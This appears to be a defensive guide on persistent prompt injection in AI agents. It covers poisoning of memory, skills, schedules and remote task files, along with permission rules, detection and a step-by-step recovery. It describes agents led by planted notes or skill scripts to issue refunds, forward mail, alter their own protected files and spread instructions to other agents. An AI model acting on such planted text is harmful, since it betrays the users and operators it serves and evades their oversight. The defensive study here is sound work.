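A disposable container helps only if a hostile page's instructions disappear with it, but many agents keep notes and settings between sessions. Cisco researchers found a way to alter Claude Code's memory so that the changes affected every project and session and survived reboots. Anthropic responded with a change in version 2.1.50.

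Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested how tampering with a live OpenClaw agent's saved files affects attacks on it. Across four models, attempts to get the agent to do something harmful succeeded 24.6% of the time with clean files, and 64% to 74% of the time after the researchers planted text or code. In one case they planted a false note saying the owner regularly issued refunds. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent issued refunds without checking.

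### Who may change what the agent keeps

Planted instructions can survive in five places. The rules below combine published advice with the principle that an agent shouldn't be able to rewrite its own instructions. Studies have tested only parts of these rules.

| Place | Who may write to it | May a session that has read untrusted text write to it? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent, through a separate program that records the source | Yes, but only notes labelled untrusted, which can't justify an action | New notes with their sources, and the exact text before a note becomes trusted |
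| Configuration and identity files | The user or an administrator | No | The old and new text side by side |
| Installed skills (add-on instructions and scripts) | An administrator, after review | No, and this includes skills the agent writes itself | The version and every change to text or code |
| Heartbeat checklist | The user | No, though the agent may suggest an entry | The exact entry, its source and how often it will run |
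| Scheduled jobs | The user, through a scheduler the agent can't edit | No, though the agent may suggest a job | The task, its timing, its permissions and an end date |

Software outside the model has to enforce these rules. Wang and colleagues tried relying on the model to follow a similar rule, telling it to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of planted changes that went through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate ones fell from 100% to 13% or less, depending on the model. The researchers checked whether the file had changed, so an update still waiting for approval counted as blocked. Some of those legitimate updates would go through if the owner answered the requests, but the owner would have more prompts to deal with.

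Making a memory file read-only doesn't reliably protect it from changes by the agent. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of changing a memory file on Linux. When the agent's own account owned the read-only file, the agent could still delete it, replace it or make it writable again. Three stricter controls blocked all six methods, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved. The operating system can't distinguish an attack from an approved update, because the same account is changing the same file. Chen and colleagues suggest passing updates through a trusted program that accepts or rejects them, though they haven't tested one.

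Such a program could label each note by the channel it came through, as *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes. A web page can imitate the user's style, but its text still arrives through the fetch tool. As in CaMeL, any summary of the text has to keep its label. Labels can stop a planted note from triggering an action, but the note may still bias an answer.

The program also has to cover notes that nobody asked the agent to save. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes agents that decide for themselves what to remember, and agents that turn a completed task into a reusable skill. A rule limited to explicit requests to remember something would miss both.

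When software asks a user to trust a note, it should save exactly the text it showed them. In *PerMIT* (2026), a proposed memory system, untrusted text becomes trusted only after the software displays it word for word and the user accepts it. The software then saves an exact copy of that text. This prevents a misleading summary from hiding an instruction, but, as with the installation guide, the user still has to recognise a bad instruction.

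Skills need a review of their code as well as their instructions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 3.3% of attacks written into a skill's instructions, but 100% of those hidden in its scripts, which the computer runs without the model reading them. Uninstalling a bad skill may not be enough, because changes it has made to memory or configuration files usually remain, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

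### Safer ways to take remote instructions

An agent that follows a live file, as Moltbook's agents did, accepts whatever instructions the file contains when the agent fetches it. The user can replace the live file with a reviewed local copy, or have software check each download before the model reads it.

| Method | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed local copy that the agent can't edit | The agent is reading the text that someone reviewed | That the reviewer caught every harmful step |
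| Fixed version with a digital fingerprint | The download is identical to the reviewed file | That the reviewed file is safe |
| Cryptographic signature | Someone with the signing key signed this exact file | That following the file is safe, or that the key is still in the right hands |

With a local copy or a fixed version, new orders from the page owner can't reach the agent until someone reviews them. A fixed version needs the fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, because a site can put different text under the same version number. Neither method covers pages that the file links to, so if a reviewed file tells the agent to follow instructions at another address, whoever controls that address can direct the agent.

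A signature alone limits who can use the remote control channel but doesn't close it. It would stop an intruder who can edit the website without having the key, but not a key owner who signs a harmful file or a company that buys both the site and the key. An intruder could also serve an old signed file again, so the software should reject outdated files. Irregular makes a similar point about signed add-ons, since an agent can do harm by combining tools that are each harmless and correctly signed.

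The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, recommends signing authorised commands and checking that nobody has altered task definitions. For a file that changes rarely, the safest arrangement is to use a signature to confirm who sent an update and have a person review the changes before the agent receives it.

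### Noticing a takeover

The simplest way to look for planted instructions is to compare the agent's files with a known-good copy. Chen and colleagues tested AIDE, a standard program for this, and it flagged 52 of 55 attacks. It also flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent had updated its own files, so an agent that saves a note every day would set off a false alarm every day.

Comparison works better for files that only the user may change, because any unapproved difference breaks that rule. On an agent without such a rule, a changed identity file or heartbeat checklist is weak evidence of a takeover, because ordinary conversations can also gradually alter these files, as *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes.

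Investigators can use logs to explain a suspicious change if the logs include the prompts, the tool calls and the text of every fetched page. The address alone isn't enough, since the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that agents have no write access to their logs. Otherwise a hijacked agent could delete the evidence. Full logs contain private data, so they need protection too.

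Network records can reveal a planted check-in, because a request to an unknown server every 30 minutes stands out. They are less useful when the orders come from a site the agent already visits. Embrace The Red also expects hijacked agents to check in only occasionally in the future, which would leave less of a pattern.

Running scheduled steps on a weaker model makes planted instructions harder to detect, because that model may be the only one to read an instruction before acting on it. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that most agents examined saved memories less carefully than new text from outside, though Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant. Embrace The Red advises users who want to save money to keep the stronger model and run the heartbeat less often.

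If notifications are suppressed, the user has no chance to notice what the model missed. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) points out that background runs and chats share memory but differ in what the user can observe. A note planted overnight can therefore affect the next morning's conversation. To help users catch this, the scheduler could send them a daily list of runs, addresses contacted and files changed. The model shouldn't be able to edit or suppress that list.

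### Published guidance and its gaps

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells users to stop the program, close off outside access, replace credentials and then review logs, transcripts and settings. It has no step for cleaning memory, scheduled jobs or the heartbeat checklist, where McCauley and colleagues planted their instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but leave the details to each organisation.

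Research offers little help with those details. *Agents of Chaos* counted 452 safeguards in the studies it reviewed, and only two concerned recovery. Of the 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard proposed against it, 382 (58%) had no evaluation.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a test of cleaning an agent's memory after someone had planted 30 hostile entries. It scored each method like this:

score = harmonic mean of (share of hostile entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the entries coming back

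Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. Scanners that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the hostile entries read like ordinary facts. Recording where each entry came from and rolling back to an earlier version were much more useful. But when an instruction was part of an otherwise true note from a trusted source, no automatic method could remove it without losing the true part, so a person has to review such notes.

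Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack could destroy backups kept under the agent's own account, while backups kept under a separate account could be used to repair all eight kinds of damage tested. The researchers already knew which backup was clean, but a real victim would have to work that out.

### A recovery after 18 fetches

Suppose a travel company's agent fetches a task file from a partner's website every four hours and follows it. The agent can read and send email, and every evening it writes a summary that two other agents read. An intruder changes the file just before the 08:00 fetch on Monday. On Thursday, shortly before 08:00, an employee notices that the mailbox is forwarding messages to a stranger. By then the agent has fetched the altered file 18 times.

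1. **Stop the agent and its schedules.** The employee shuts the agent down from outside, disables every scheduled job and blocks outgoing connections before the next fetch. Asking the agent to stop would rely on the model that the intruder controls. Removing only the known task could leave a second one running, like the scheduled job in Zenity's attack.

2. **Preserve the logs.** The company copies the logs, transcripts, memory and settings to storage the agent can't reach. OpenClaw keeps its main log in a temporary folder by default, and some computers empty that folder when they restart. If the company saved the text from each fetch, it may find that the 18 fetches brought only three different sets of orders. If it saved only the address, it has to assume that any of them could have been different.

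3. **Revoke credentials.** Working from another computer, the company replaces the agent's passwords and access tokens and ends its open login sessions. It also replaces any credentials in the agent's notes. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes how these can get there during normal work, when a user asks the agent to save the key points of a configuration file. The forwarding rule needs separate removal, because a new password may not cancel it.

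4. **Remove planted instructions.** The company checks all five places for changes since 08:00 on Monday. It moves suspicious entries into quarantine before deleting anything, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises, so that investigators can still trace what came from them. Any summary the agent made from a quarantined note goes there too.

5. **Rebuild from a clean copy.** The company sets up a new machine and restores Sunday's backup, provided that the logs show the earlier task files were harmless. This loses three days of legitimate notes, which someone can review and add back. The agent gets a reviewed local copy of the task file. Its email and network access return in stages, after tests with harmless tasks and fake credentials.

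6. **Check other agents.** The two other agents have each read three of the evening summaries, so there were six chances for an instruction to spread. Their owners pause them on Thursday morning and search their memory, schedules and outgoing messages for anything that came from the summaries. If one of them passed something on, the search has to follow it. An infected agent that keeps running could send the instructions back to the rebuilt one.

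Published advice differs on when to revoke credentials. *SoK* and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) both include revocation in the initial containment, before investigators collect evidence. The travel company can revoke credentials and collect evidence at the same time if two people are available. If only one is, that person should revoke credentials first, because the intruder may have copied the mailbox credentials and could keep using them after the agent stops.
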